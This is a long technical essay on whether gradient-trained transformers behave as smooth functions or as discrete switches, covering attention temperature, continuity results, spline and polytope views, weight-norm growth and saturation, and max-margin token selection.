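# Whether gradient-trained transformers learn discrete switches or smooth functions

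## What it means for a transformer to switch or to vary smoothly

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a prediction. In a language model, the prediction is a probability for every symbol that could come next, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Researchers who study the inner workings of these networks describe the same arithmetic in two ways that seem to conflict. One description is that a trained transformer is a smooth function, fitted to data much as a statistician fits a curve to points, so a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. The other is that it contains switches, parts that are either on or off and that send different inputs through different parts of the network.

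### The parts of a transformer

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the network. GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each of its embeddings has 768 entries, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

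The embedding and information about the token's position form the initial residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. GPT-2 Small has twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. A normalisation step before each layer rescales the vector to keep its size within bounds.

Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at position i the layer computes a query qᵢ, and from the vector at each position j a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, in each case by multiplying with a matrix of learned weights. The attention score sᵢⱼ is the inner product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

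pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ / T) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ / T)

The output at position i is the weighted average Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ. In a language model, the sums run only over positions up to i, so no position uses later text. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their results.

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the average favors the highest-scoring tokens. The usual formula sets T = 1. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the weights at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 10 they are nearly equal (0.37, 0.33, 0.30), and at T = 0.1 the first token has 0.99995 of the total. Dividing the temperature by ten has the same effect as multiplying every score by ten, which larger query and key weights can do while T stays fixed. How concentrated the weights are therefore depends on the logit spread, the difference between a head's highest and lowest score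 on an input (here 2), relative to the temperature. The limit as T goes to zero is hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token or shares it equally among tied ones.

The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, processes each position separately:

FF(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

In GPT-2 Small, the first matrix expands 768 numbers to 3,072, the activation function φ acts on each of them separately, and the second matrix brings the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 units is a neuron. The simplest common choice of φ is the ReLU, max(u, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses the GELU, which has almost the same shape but with a rounded corner.

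Training starts from random weights. The network predicts the next token of a text, a loss function scores the prediction (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token), and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A true step function has slope zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope at all, so it provides no information about which way to move the weights. This is a large part of why transformers contain softmax and GELU where an engineer building a router by hand would write "pick the largest".

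### Continuity and steepness

A function is continuous if the change in its output can be kept as small as desired by making the change in its input small enough. It is differentiable if it has a definite slope at every point. The ReLU is continuous but not differentiable, because it has a corner at zero. The Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepness as the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. A local version measures the steepness at one input.

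A standard transformer consists of matrix products, exponentials, divisions by sums that are never zero, and activation functions. Each of these is continuous, so their composition, the map from embeddings to output probabilities, is continuous too. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward layers and the output can jump where the selection changes. For models with activations such as GELU, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from embeddings to the last position's final vector is real-analytic. This is stronger than continuity and means that the map equals a convergent power series around every point. The result holds if the normalisation step contains the usual small constant that prevents division by zero.

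A real-analytic function cannot be constant over a region unless it is constant everywhere. So a GELU network, which is real-analytic, has no perfect switches, only units whose output is nearly constant on each side of a threshold. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors, and they found no identical pair in billions of comparisons on six language models. Switching in these networks can therefore greatly shrink the difference between two inputs, but it does not remove it.

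None of this limits how steep the map can be. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In practice, normalisation keeps the inputs bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) showed that for n tokens of bounded size, the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer is at most a constant times √n. On real text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, the local steepness grew more slowly, at about the fourth root of n. But the constant multiplying √n depends on the learned weights and the size of the vectors, and in the limit of very long sequences the worst case grows exponentially with the square of that size. So every trained model has an upper bound on its steepness, but finding that bound requires examining the model.

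The simplest case is a single gate that computes sigmoid(g x), where x is the input, g is a learned gain, and sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). The gate's output rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0, where its slope is greatest and equals g/4. The output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over an interval of x about 4.4/g wide.

| Gain g | Output at x = −0.1 | Output at x = 0.1 | Greatest slope | Width of transition |
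|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 25 | 0.044 |

All three gates are infinitely differentiable, so all three are smooth in the mathematical sense. But between inputs of −0.1 and 0.1, the output of the gate with g = 1 barely changes, while the gate with g = 100 is effectively a switch. Below, "smooth" therefore means varying gradually, with small changes in input producing proportionately small changes in output. A switch, or gate, is a unit whose output is nearly constant on either side of a threshold and changes steeply across it. Routing means choosing, based on the input, which part of the network determines the output.

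Attention contains the same gate. With only two tokens to attend to, whose scores are s₁ and s₂, the softmax weight on the first at temperature T is exactly sigmoid((s₁ − s₂)/T), so 1/T has the same role as g.

Whether a gate acts as a switch depends on the range of its inputs as well as its gain. If every input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the gate with g = 100 varies gradually between 0.27 and 0.73 and never acts as a switch. If every input is either below −5 or above 5, even the gate with g = 1 acts as one, because its output is always below 0.01 or above 0.99.

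Steepness also affects learning. The steepest gate in the table has a slope of 25 at its centre but only about 0.005 at x = 0.1, so gradient descent gets very little signal from inputs that fall clearly to either side of the centre. Whether training increases the gains is a question for the theory of saturation. A network is saturated when scaling up all its weights no longer changes its behaviour, because its soft functions already act like steps.

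### Continuous in embeddings, discrete in text

A transformer is a continuous function of its input embeddings, but text covers only a tiny part of the embedding space. The vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings are isolated points, and every edit to a text is a jump from one point to another.

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the question "Are ★ red?", with a blend of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas" in place of the star. As the blend shifted from one fruit to the other, the model's answer moved gradually between yes and no. No token has any of these intermediate embeddings, so a user who types words sees the answer change abruptly, even though the model's output varies gradually with the embedding.

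Any rule on a finite set of isolated points agrees with some continuous function, which limits a common argument that continuous networks are badly suited to rules. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the carries in addition as its example: 499 + 500 is 999, and raising one digit by one changes every digit of the answer. A continuous approximation to such a jump must have a transition region. If inputs can take any value, the network makes errors near the threshold when this region is wide and is oversensitive there when it is narrow. But no digit lies between 0 and 1, so for sums of a fixed length the transition can sit in a gap where no input falls. The function's steepness there must be at least the difference in output divided by the distance between the embeddings. The argument has more force for sums of unlimited length, as Yuan and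 colleagues note, because the carries multiply and the guarantees of approximation theory cover only bounded domains.

Continuity can also be defined for text, with the fraction of differing tokens as the distance between two texts. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved a continuity theorem for transformers with bounded position encodings. For every tolerance ε there is a fraction δ such that two texts of equal length, with the same last token and at most a fraction δ of their tokens different, give output probabilities within ε of each other. In one test, they gave language models a run of 190 zeros, then changed a single zero at a random place before the end. No model changed its prediction of the next symbol in any of 100 such variants.

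The theorem still allows the answer to an ordinary question to depend on one word. In a prompt of twenty tokens, changing one token alters five per cent of the text, which may well exceed δ, and the theorem does not cover changes to the last token. Software that always picks the most likely token also adds a real jump after the network has produced its probabilities, because a tiny change in the input can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

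### Two views of one function

The smooth-function view draws on approximation theory. Under the classical universal approximation theorem, as given in *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025), a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of compact support (one that is zero outside some bounded region) as closely as desired. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, extended this to transformers, which can approximate any continuous map from sequences to sequences on a bounded, closed domain. These results make it natural to think of training as curve-fitting and of each feed-forward layer as tracing a smooth surface.

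The theorem gives this picture less support than its name suggests, because it guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't establish what gradient descent finds. Its proof also shows that a network can approximate a smooth function by switching among many constant values. *An EM Approach to Non-autoregressive Conditional Sequence Generation* (2020) describes the first step, which replaces the continuous target with a piecewise-constant function. *Sampled Transformer for Point Sets* (2023) describes the next step, which builds that function with a modified transformer that uses a hard maximum instead of softmax. An ordinary transformer then approximates the modified one.

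A more exact account of what the network computes comes from splines. A spline is a function pieced together from polynomials, one for each region of the input space, that join up at the boundaries. *SplineCam* (2023), a method for drawing these regions, uses the simplest kind, in which every piece is affine: a linear function plus a constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, proved that a large class of networks with activations such as ReLU are compositions of such splines. For an input x in a given region the output is

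f(x) = A[x] x + b[x]

where the matrix A[x] and the vector b[x] depend only on the region. The computation thus has two steps, finding the region that contains x and applying that region's affine map. The regions need no separate specification, because the weights that set the slopes also fix the boundaries. Such a function is piecewise affine, and each region, within which no neuron changes between on and off, is a linear region. The account is still in use: *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) restates it as groundwork for its own analysis.

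*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) makes the link to switching explicit. Each ReLU neuron in a first layer divides the input space with a flat boundary, and the neuron is on for inputs on one side and off for inputs on the other. Writing 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off gives a binary string, which the paper calls a spline code. The code identifies both a region of the input space and a pathway through the network, which is the set of neurons that pass a signal on.

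A network with two neurons shows why this does not settle the dispute. Suppose it computes ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1). Its output is 0 for negative x, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1/k, and then stays at 1. For any positive k, it has three linear regions, with codes 00, 10 and 11. But the function is a gentle ramp when k = 1 and inputs are spread between 0 and 1, and a switch when k = 100 and most inputs lie outside the narrow stretch from 0 to 0.01.

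The switching view starts from an analogy with electrical relays. In 1937 Claude Shannon showed that relay circuits can carry out Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false. A relay is a continuous physical device, but an engineer can ignore the strength of the current and reason only about which relays are open and which are closed. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) applies this idea to the feed-forward layers of GPT-2. It reports binary routing of continuous signals, in which on/off patterns among neurons mark which tokens need nonlinear processing, while graded values still carry information about how much they need. This is a weaker claim than Shannon's, in which the current's strength carried no information.

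Balogh accepts the spline account and starts from it. He asks whether the boundaries between regions serve to follow a gradually bending surface or to separate inputs that the model treats differently. A defender of the smooth view accepts the same regions and holds that their boundaries follow the surface.

The shared description is exact for a transformer's feed-forward layers when they use ReLU, but a GELU has no corner, and attention multiplies values by weights that depend on the input, so neither is piecewise affine. In *From Hard to Soft*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) connect the ReLU to smooth activation functions by replacing the hard selection of a region with probabilities. A parameter β between 0 and 1 sets how hard the selection is. Applied to the ReLU, this gives u · sigmoid(g u) with gain g = β/(1 − β), which is the gate from the table multiplied by its own input. At β =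 0.5 the gain is 1 and the selection is soft, and as β approaches 1 the function approaches the ReLU. The GELU is close to the member of this family with a gain of about 1.7. Balestriero and Baraniuk also point out that the hard version keeps no information about how far the input lies from the boundary.

### Four tests

Both sides can accept the same formula, so evidence has to come from measurements on trained networks. Four kinds of measurement are relevant.

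1. How steep is the transition? A Lipschitz constant or a gain is a start, but the figure depends on units: if x doubles in scale and g halves, nothing has changed. The useful comparison is between the width of the transition and the typical distance between inputs.

2. Do real inputs avoid the transition? For a single neuron this means collecting its inputs over a large body of text. Two clumps with a gap at the threshold point to a switch, and one broad hump across the middle points to a graded response. The properties of the activation function cannot answer this, since every GELU has a nearly flat side and a nearly straight side whether or not the data keep to them.

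3. Does binarisation lose information? Binarisation replaces a graded activation by on or off, and the test is how much worse some prediction becomes. The result depends on what one tries to predict. Balogh found almost no loss when the target was whether a token needed nonlinear processing, and a clear loss when it was the size of the layer's output. A yes-or-no target favours on/off features from the outset, so a result of the first kind is weaker evidence for switching than it looks.

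4. Does intervening on the supposed switch change behaviour? An experimenter forces the unit on or off and watches the output. A neuron can track a decision perfectly without causing it, as a warning lamp tracks a fault. When Balogh set to zero the neuron that best marked the tokens needing nonlinear processing, the model's predictions hardly changed.

The tests can disagree about the same unit. A neuron may have a steep transition but receive half its inputs inside it, or it may be binarised without loss yet have no effect when its value is forced. A null result on the fourth test is ambiguous because other neurons may compensate for the missing one, in which case the switch is real but spread over a group. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to intervene on the whole group at once, which risks pushing the network into internal states that no text would produce.

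## How growing weights push a network toward on/off behaviour

How closely a gate resembles a switch depends on its gain, which in a trained network is set by the weights. If training keeps making the weights larger, soft gates should become more like switches on their own. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a theorem and tested it on the language models of the time.

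### The limit of large weights

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network on input x when its weights are θ, a long list of numbers. Multiply every weight by the same factor c and let c grow. The saturated network is what remains in the limit:

sf(x; θ) = lim f(x; cθ) as c → ∞

An attention head quickly approaches its limit, hard attention, as its weights grow, because each score is a product of a query and a key. Doubling both the query and key weights multiplies the scores by four. In the earlier example with scores 2, 1 and 0, this raises the first token's attention weight from 0.67 to 0.98.

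Feed-forward neurons respond differently to growing weights. ReLU(cu) equals c · ReLU(u) for c > 0, so larger weights scale up a ReLU neuron's output without changing its shape. A GELU neuron gets a sharper corner, but its output stays graded for positive inputs. Saturation is therefore mostly a prediction about attention in the standard transformer, and it doesn't imply that neurons carry only on/off information.

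Suppose the weights at training step t approach c(t) · θ′, where c(t) is a single number that grows without bound and θ′ is a fixed list of nonzero numbers. The theorem states that the network's output on each input then converges to that of a saturated network. The proof simply substitutes c(t) · θ′ for the weights, which turns the limit over training time into the limit that defines a saturated network. The difficulty is in the assumption, which requires every weight to grow forever, all of them to grow at the same rate up to a constant factor, and the direction of the weight vector to settle.

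The convergence is also pointwise, meaning that it holds for each input separately and no single weight scale is large enough for all inputs. A sigmoid gate whose input is 0.001 needs a gain of about 4,600 before its output reaches 0.99. Whether a network looks saturated therefore depends on where the data lie, as it does for a single gate.

### Why the weights grow

One reason to expect growth is that a classification loss can reward size for its own sake. The argument uses homogeneity. A function is k-homogeneous in its weights if multiplying them all by c multiplies the output by cᵏ. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property exactly. A transformer doesn't, because softmax does not pass scale through, but once the scores are large, scaling them further hardly changes the softmax. Merrill and colleagues therefore call f approximately k-homogeneous if there are constants d and ρ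 such that

|f(x; cθ) − cᵏ f(x; θ)| ≤ exp(−d‖θ‖)

for every c ≥ 1 and all weights with ‖θ‖ ≥ ρ. Here ‖θ‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They prove this with k = 1 for a transformer encoder without biases. Each matrix product adds a factor of c, normalisation strips these factors away, and the learned gain after the normalisation puts one back. A linear classifier on top makes k = 2. The proof works only if normalisation comes before each layer's output joins the residual stream, and fails for the opposite order.

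Now suppose such a network already ranks the right answer first, ahead of its only rival by a score of 2. Its loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), about 0.13. Doubling every weight raises the lead to about 8 and cuts the loss to about 0.0003, although no prediction has changed. The loss never reaches zero, so no finite set of weights is the best one. (In simpler networks, earlier theory adds that the direction of the weights moves toward the solution with the widest margin between classes.)

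Growing weights keep lowering the loss only if the network predicts its training data correctly, and text is not that predictable. If one continuation follows a context 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, the average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the first continuation's score leads by ln 4, about 1.4. Doubling that lead raises the loss to 0.62. Training therefore favours moderate output scores in a model that cannot memorise its corpus. The model's attention could still sharpen if the last layer compensated, but the loss no longer pushes all the weights to grow at once.

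The outward push does show up in tasks that a network can memorise. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), a study of small tasks such as modular addition, finds that output scores grow very large because these tasks are easy to overfit and because the gradients line up with a direction that lowers the loss just by scaling the scores up. But Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) report in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that after memorisation the scores stop growing at a balance between weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and ε, a small constant that keeps the optimiser Adam from dividing by nearly zero.

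Merrill and colleagues measured the norm of the weights in 104 checkpoints from the training of T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew almost exactly as the square root of the number of training steps, and it grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones. It also grew in the 38-million-parameter language models that they trained themselves on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank.

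The square root is informative, because it shows which way the steps point. If each step δ is at right angles to the weights, Pythagoras gives

‖θ + δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + ‖δ‖²

so with steps of constant size the squared norm grows linearly and the norm as √t. If the steps instead pointed along the weights, as they would if enlarging the weights were the main way to lower the loss, T5's learning-rate schedule would allow growth as fast as exp(√t). The measured cosine between step and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then sank toward zero. T5's weights grew mostly as a by-product of moving sideways. So the argument from the loss is correct as mathematics but probably isn't what drove the growth in this model.

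This also weakens the evidence that the direction settles. Merrill and colleagues found that the cosine between successive checkpoints quickly approached 1 and interpreted this as convergence. But a random walk in many dimensions behaves the same way. The cosine between its positions at steps t and t + s is about √(t/(t + s)), which tends to 1 as t grows for any fixed s, even though the direction keeps drifting. Comparing checkpoints at t and 4t would be a better test, since a random walk gives a cosine of only about 0.5.

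### The scaling test

Merrill and colleagues tested how close trained models come to their limits by multiplying all of a model's weights by 1,000 and comparing its internal vectors with those of the original. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They ran 100 English sentences through the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and XLNet, four language models from 2018 to 2020.

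In the last layer, T5 and XLNet scored at least 0.9. RoBERTa scored 0.65, though it scored 0.94 one layer earlier, and BERT scored lowest. Untrained copies of the models, except T5, scored near 0, so training had moved the models toward saturation. Merrill and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa scored higher than BERT, which has almost the same design, because it was trained for longer. The small language models reached 1.00.

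Since scaling barely changed the small models, one can study their saturated versions instead. In those trained on the Penn Treebank, most heads fell into two groups, one attending to about 1 position and the other to about 41. The text window was 83 tokens long and no position could attend to later ones, so 41 is roughly the average number of positions available, and heads in the second group were averaging over every available position. Such averages let a network count. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, explains that a machine with two counters can check that a string has equal runs of a's, b's and c's, but no number of counters is enough to match two kinds of nested brackets.

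These head counts are weaker evidence for learned switches than they look. Merrill and colleagues counted positions after scaling, which makes any head that scores one position clearly highest attend only to that position, so the procedure partly produces the peak at 1. The peak at 41 is more surprising, because the scores of those heads were nearly equal even after scaling. But those heads average over all positions rather than selecting any, so they aren't switches. In the variant that predicted text much better, a few heads also lay between the two groups.

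Cosine similarity can also be high when two vectors differ substantially. At 0.9 the vectors are 26 degrees apart, and the part of one at right angles to the other is 44 per cent of its length. At 0.65 that part is 76 per cent. If all the vectors in a layer share a large common component, any two of them will look similar, whatever the network computes. Comparing vectors from unrelated sentences would show how much of the 0.9 comes from this component. An untrained network can't replace that comparison, because training may create the component. A high cosine similarity also doesn't guarantee that the scaled model predicts the same words as the original.

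The network also stays far from the limit, because the norm grows as √t and doubling it therefore takes four times as many steps. The norm of the whole encoder is also only an indirect measure of how sharp the attention heads are. A head's sharpness depends on the size of its scores, which can stay the same while other weights grow.

### Holding growth in check

No one appears to have repeated the scaling test on a large model from 2025 or 2026. The recent measurements cover norms and attention scores, and most come from engineers who treat growth as a fault to prevent.

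The oldest remedy is weight decay. Merrill and colleagues tried it on small models for a single pass through the data and found that large values could stop the growth, while a common default of 0.01 did not. Recent runs often use more. The effect follows from the same right-angled triangle as before. Each step adds η²U² to the squared norm, where η is the learning rate and U the size of the optimiser's update, while decay of strength λ removes a fraction of about 2ηλ. The two cancel when

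‖W‖ ≈ U √(η / 2λ)

so the norm of a weight matrix W ends up at a level set by the training settings, however long training lasts. This simple version ignores correlations between updates. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) uses a similar model and cautions that it does not predict the norm accurately in practice, though its equilibrium is still a useful guide.

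*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) derives a fuller formula with the same dependence on η/λ and checks it on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The norms of the query, key and value matrices rose as the learning rate warmed up and fell as it decayed. Without weight decay, the norms kept growing. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that removing weight decay consistently raised the norm in models with a billion parameters trained on 96 billion tokens.

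*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record, publishing every stage of a training run on 400 billion tokens with a weight decay of 0.1. The query and key matrices, which set the sharpness of attention, stopped growing somewhere between 120 and 180 billion tokens. The value matrices, which set the size of attention's output, kept growing to the end, at a slowing rate. This difference breaks the theorem's assumption where it matters for switching, in the weights that control sharpness.

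*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) finds that stronger weight decay brings more frequent loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss during training) across five ways of arranging normalisation in a transformer.

Wen and colleagues control the size directly by fixing the norm of each attention and feed-forward matrix at its starting value, so that training changes only the direction. A standard baseline would need 20 to 30 per cent more tokens to reach the same loss as this method with the Muon optimiser, but only about 10 per cent more to match Muon with weight decay. A language model can therefore perform well without its weight matrices growing. Such a model may still be able to sharpen its attention, because the learned gains in its normalisation steps remain free to grow.

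Query-key normalisation rescales each query and key to a fixed length before taking their inner product, so larger query and key matrices no longer produce larger attention scores. In two runs by Wen and colleagues with the same product of learning rate and weight decay, the query and key norms differed by a factor of about two, but the loss curves nearly coincided. In models with this normalisation, a weight norm is a poor guide to how sharply a head attends.

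Many versions of the method multiply the normalised vectors by a learned gain, and this gain can grow instead. Donaghy and colleagues describe the product of the query and key gains as an unbounded attention temperature. In an earlier run, their gains rose steadily to compensate for a bug in a low-precision attention routine, which was returning zero gradients for the queries. They fixed the routine and removed the gains as a precaution.

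Without gains, queries and keys of dimension d have length √d, so no attention score can exceed √d, which is 11.3 for the 128-dimensional heads of OPEN-1B. Attention therefore stays soft even in the limit that Merrill and colleagues defined, where all the weights are scaled up indefinitely. But it can still be sharp enough to act like a switch. If one token had the maximum score and 4,095 others had scores of zero, that token would get about 95 per cent of the attention weight.

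Attention scores can explode when nothing limits them. Before training Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, Moonshot AI trained a smaller model with plain Muon. Its largest attention scores passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes the remedy, QK-Clip, which checks each head's largest score after every training step. If the score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks that head's query and key weights just enough to bring it back to 100. In the plain version of the method, a score of 400 means halving both sets of weights. The team could not use query-key normalisation because their attention design never computes the full keys when the model is in use.

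Only a small share of heads needed clipping. In the full run, the largest scores reached the ceiling of 100 early, then fell below it after about 30 per cent of training and settled. If training always favoured larger scores, they would have stayed at 100. The explosion looks more like an early instability that depends on the optimiser, since the team saw it less often with AdamW, the usual choice. Normalising queries and keys seems to prevent it at small scale. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) did this in a model of 160 million parameters trained with Muon, and the largest scores stayed moderate.

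How decisively a head attends depends on the logit spread rather than the size of the scores, so attention is flat if every token in view scores close to 100. Some heads also have very large scores for reasons unrelated to the content of the text. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured every head of a language model before and after fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training. About 27 heads had scores above 100, and these were attention sinks, heads that direct their attention to an uninformative token. Constant terms added to the queries and keys produced these high scores. Fine-tuning changed the largest score by at most one per cent and the query and key norms by less than 0.05 per cent, so growth had stopped in that setting.

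Sinks also suggest why training keeps widening the score differences in some heads. A head with nothing to contribute would do best with weights of exactly zero on most tokens, but softmax reaches zero only at infinite score differences. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) proposed a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then cuts them off at 0 and 1. This produces exact zeros and ones at finite scores, and because a clipped weight passes back no gradient, it no longer drives the scores further apart. The head becomes more like a switch while its scores stay small.

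### A hand-built solution that training does not find

Researchers often choose the weights of saturated transformers by hand to show that they can perform a task. A standard example is MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether more than half the digits in a string of zeros and ones are ones. One attention layer is enough. If all query and key weights are zero, every token receives the same attention, so the layer can average the digits, and the answer is yes when the average exceeds one half.

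Small experiments from 2026 tested whether gradient descent arrives at this solution. The model was a minimal transformer with a single head, one-dimensional embeddings, an average over positions and a linear classifier. After training with Adam on strings of length 11, it classified every test string of length 301 correctly in all ten runs. But its attention was never uniform. Attention scores were about +0.55 between tokens of equal value and about −0.55 between tokens of different value, so the zeros and the ones formed two clusters. This difference of 1.10 gives a matching token about three times the softmax weight of a non-matching one, which is a mild preference rather than a switch.

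Training with hard attention instead of softmax did not produce the hand-built solution either. Only about half the runs succeeded with little data, while about nine in ten succeeded with 10,000 to 30,000 examples, again by clustering. In the one-number model, Adam never failed, but plain gradient descent stayed at chance.

The theorem helps explain why the learned solution differs. It requires a limiting direction with no zeros, but the hand-built solution sets exactly the weights that control attention to zero. If the weights grew, any small preference for matching tokens would harden into attention to matching tokens alone. The clustering solution would still work, because each 1 would attend only to 1s and each 0 only to 0s, and the average over positions would still give the fraction of 1s. The small model therefore learned a solution that works equally well with soft or hard attention,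 and its attention was still soft after training.

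## How training teaches attention to pick single tokens

In the MAJORITY task every digit counts equally, so singling one out doesn't help. In other tasks, one token carries the answer. For example, if "Anna" appears again after "Anna Keller arrived first", the model needs to retrieve "Keller", and attention weight on any other word dilutes the result. For tasks like this, theory predicts that gradient descent pushes attention toward selecting a single token.

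### The max-margin result

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, study one attention head that labels a sequence +1 or −1. Token t of sequence i has an embedding xᵢₜ and a key kᵢₜ. A trainable vector p serves as the query, and a fixed vector v turns the attention-weighted average of the tokens into a number:

f(Xᵢ) = Σₜ aᵢₜ (v · xᵢₜ), where the weights aᵢₜ are the softmax of the scores p · kᵢₜ

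We define the usefulness of a token as yᵢ(v · xᵢₜ), where yᵢ is the correct label. It measures how far the token would push the output toward that label if it had all the attention. Then yᵢ f(Xᵢ) is the average usefulness of the tokens, weighted by attention. This average can get arbitrarily close to the usefulness of the best token, but can't equal it while a worse token has any weight. If the loss falls whenever the average rises, a longer p can always lower the loss slightly, so no finite p is optimal.

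The theorem also gives the direction in which p grows. It is the direction of the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖p‖ subject to p · (kᵢ,chosen − kᵢₜ) ≥ 1 for every sequence i and every other token t

So p points along the shortest vector that scores the chosen token at least 1 above every rival in every sequence. The choice of 1 affects this vector's length but not its direction. A support vector machine, which separates two classes of points by the widest possible gap, solves a problem of the same form, hence the term "max-margin". When p is c times as long as this vector, each rival's attention weight is at most exp(−c) times the chosen token's.

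One of the paper's simulations has a useful token with key (−0.1, 1) and two useless ones with keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). The solution is p ≈ (−0.10, 0.99), which gives the useful token a score exactly 1 above that of the token at (0, 0) and about 1.1 above that of the token at (1, 0). The useful token gets 59 per cent of the attention at this length of p and 99 per cent at five times the length.

The result requires a loss that always decreases as yᵢ f(Xᵢ) grows and whose slope is bounded and changes gradually. The logistic loss qualifies, and so does the negative of yᵢ f(Xᵢ). The keys must also allow some p to score the chosen token highest in every sequence. If all the other tokens within a sequence are also equally useless, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that p grows without bound from any starting point. But their proof that its direction converges to the one that selects the best tokens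 covers only training sets with a single sequence.

With more sequences, or with rivals of unequal usefulness, the guarantee is local. A token's neighbours are the rivals that score exactly 1 below it in its own max-margin solution. If the token is more useful than its neighbours, and p starts out long enough and pointing close enough to that solution's direction, then p keeps to this direction and grows forever, even if the sequence contains a more useful token.

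This happens because softmax weights depend exponentially on the scores. Suppose the chosen token has usefulness 0.5, a neighbour that scores 1 lower has usefulness 0, and a third token that scores 2 lower has usefulness 1. Once p has grown fivefold, the neighbour's weight relative to the chosen token is exp(−5), about 0.007, and the better token's is exp(−10), about 0.00005. Nearly all of the gradient then goes toward suppressing the neighbour, and almost none toward raising the better token. A head's attention can therefore harden around the wrong token, and the harder it becomes, the less likely the head is to switch to a better one.

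The follow-up paper, *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023), extends the argument to the key and query matrices of self-attention. It proves that the required separation is possible for almost every dataset if the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are training sequences, and at least T − 1 for sequences of T tokens. In random trials with five sequences of five tokens, the share of runs that ended on the best tokens approached 100 per cent as the dimension grew. Language models have far too few dimensions to meet this condition. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 768 and was trained on millions of documents. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee separation for language models, though it may still be possible because text has a lot of structure.

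### A two-token example

How fast does selection harden? Suppose a head sees two tokens, a useful one with value +1 and a useless one with value −1, and the loss is minus the output. Let z be the gap between their attention scores. The useful token has weight a = sigmoid(z), the output is 2a − 1, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

dz/dt = 2a(1 − a)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Starting from z = 0, the exact solution is t = z + (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. For large t this means that z ≈ ln(2t), and the weight left on the useless token is about 1/(2t).

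| Training time t | Score gap z | Weight on the useful token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 5.24 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 7.59 | 0.9995 |

Each tenfold increase in training adds only about 2.3 to the gap, because the factor a(1 − a) shrinks as the useful token's weight, a, approaches 1. The head therefore gets closer to hard attention but never reaches it. A little weight decay stops the gap from growing much earlier. With an extra term of −0.01z in the equation, the gap levels off near z = 3.9, where the useful token's weight is 0.98.

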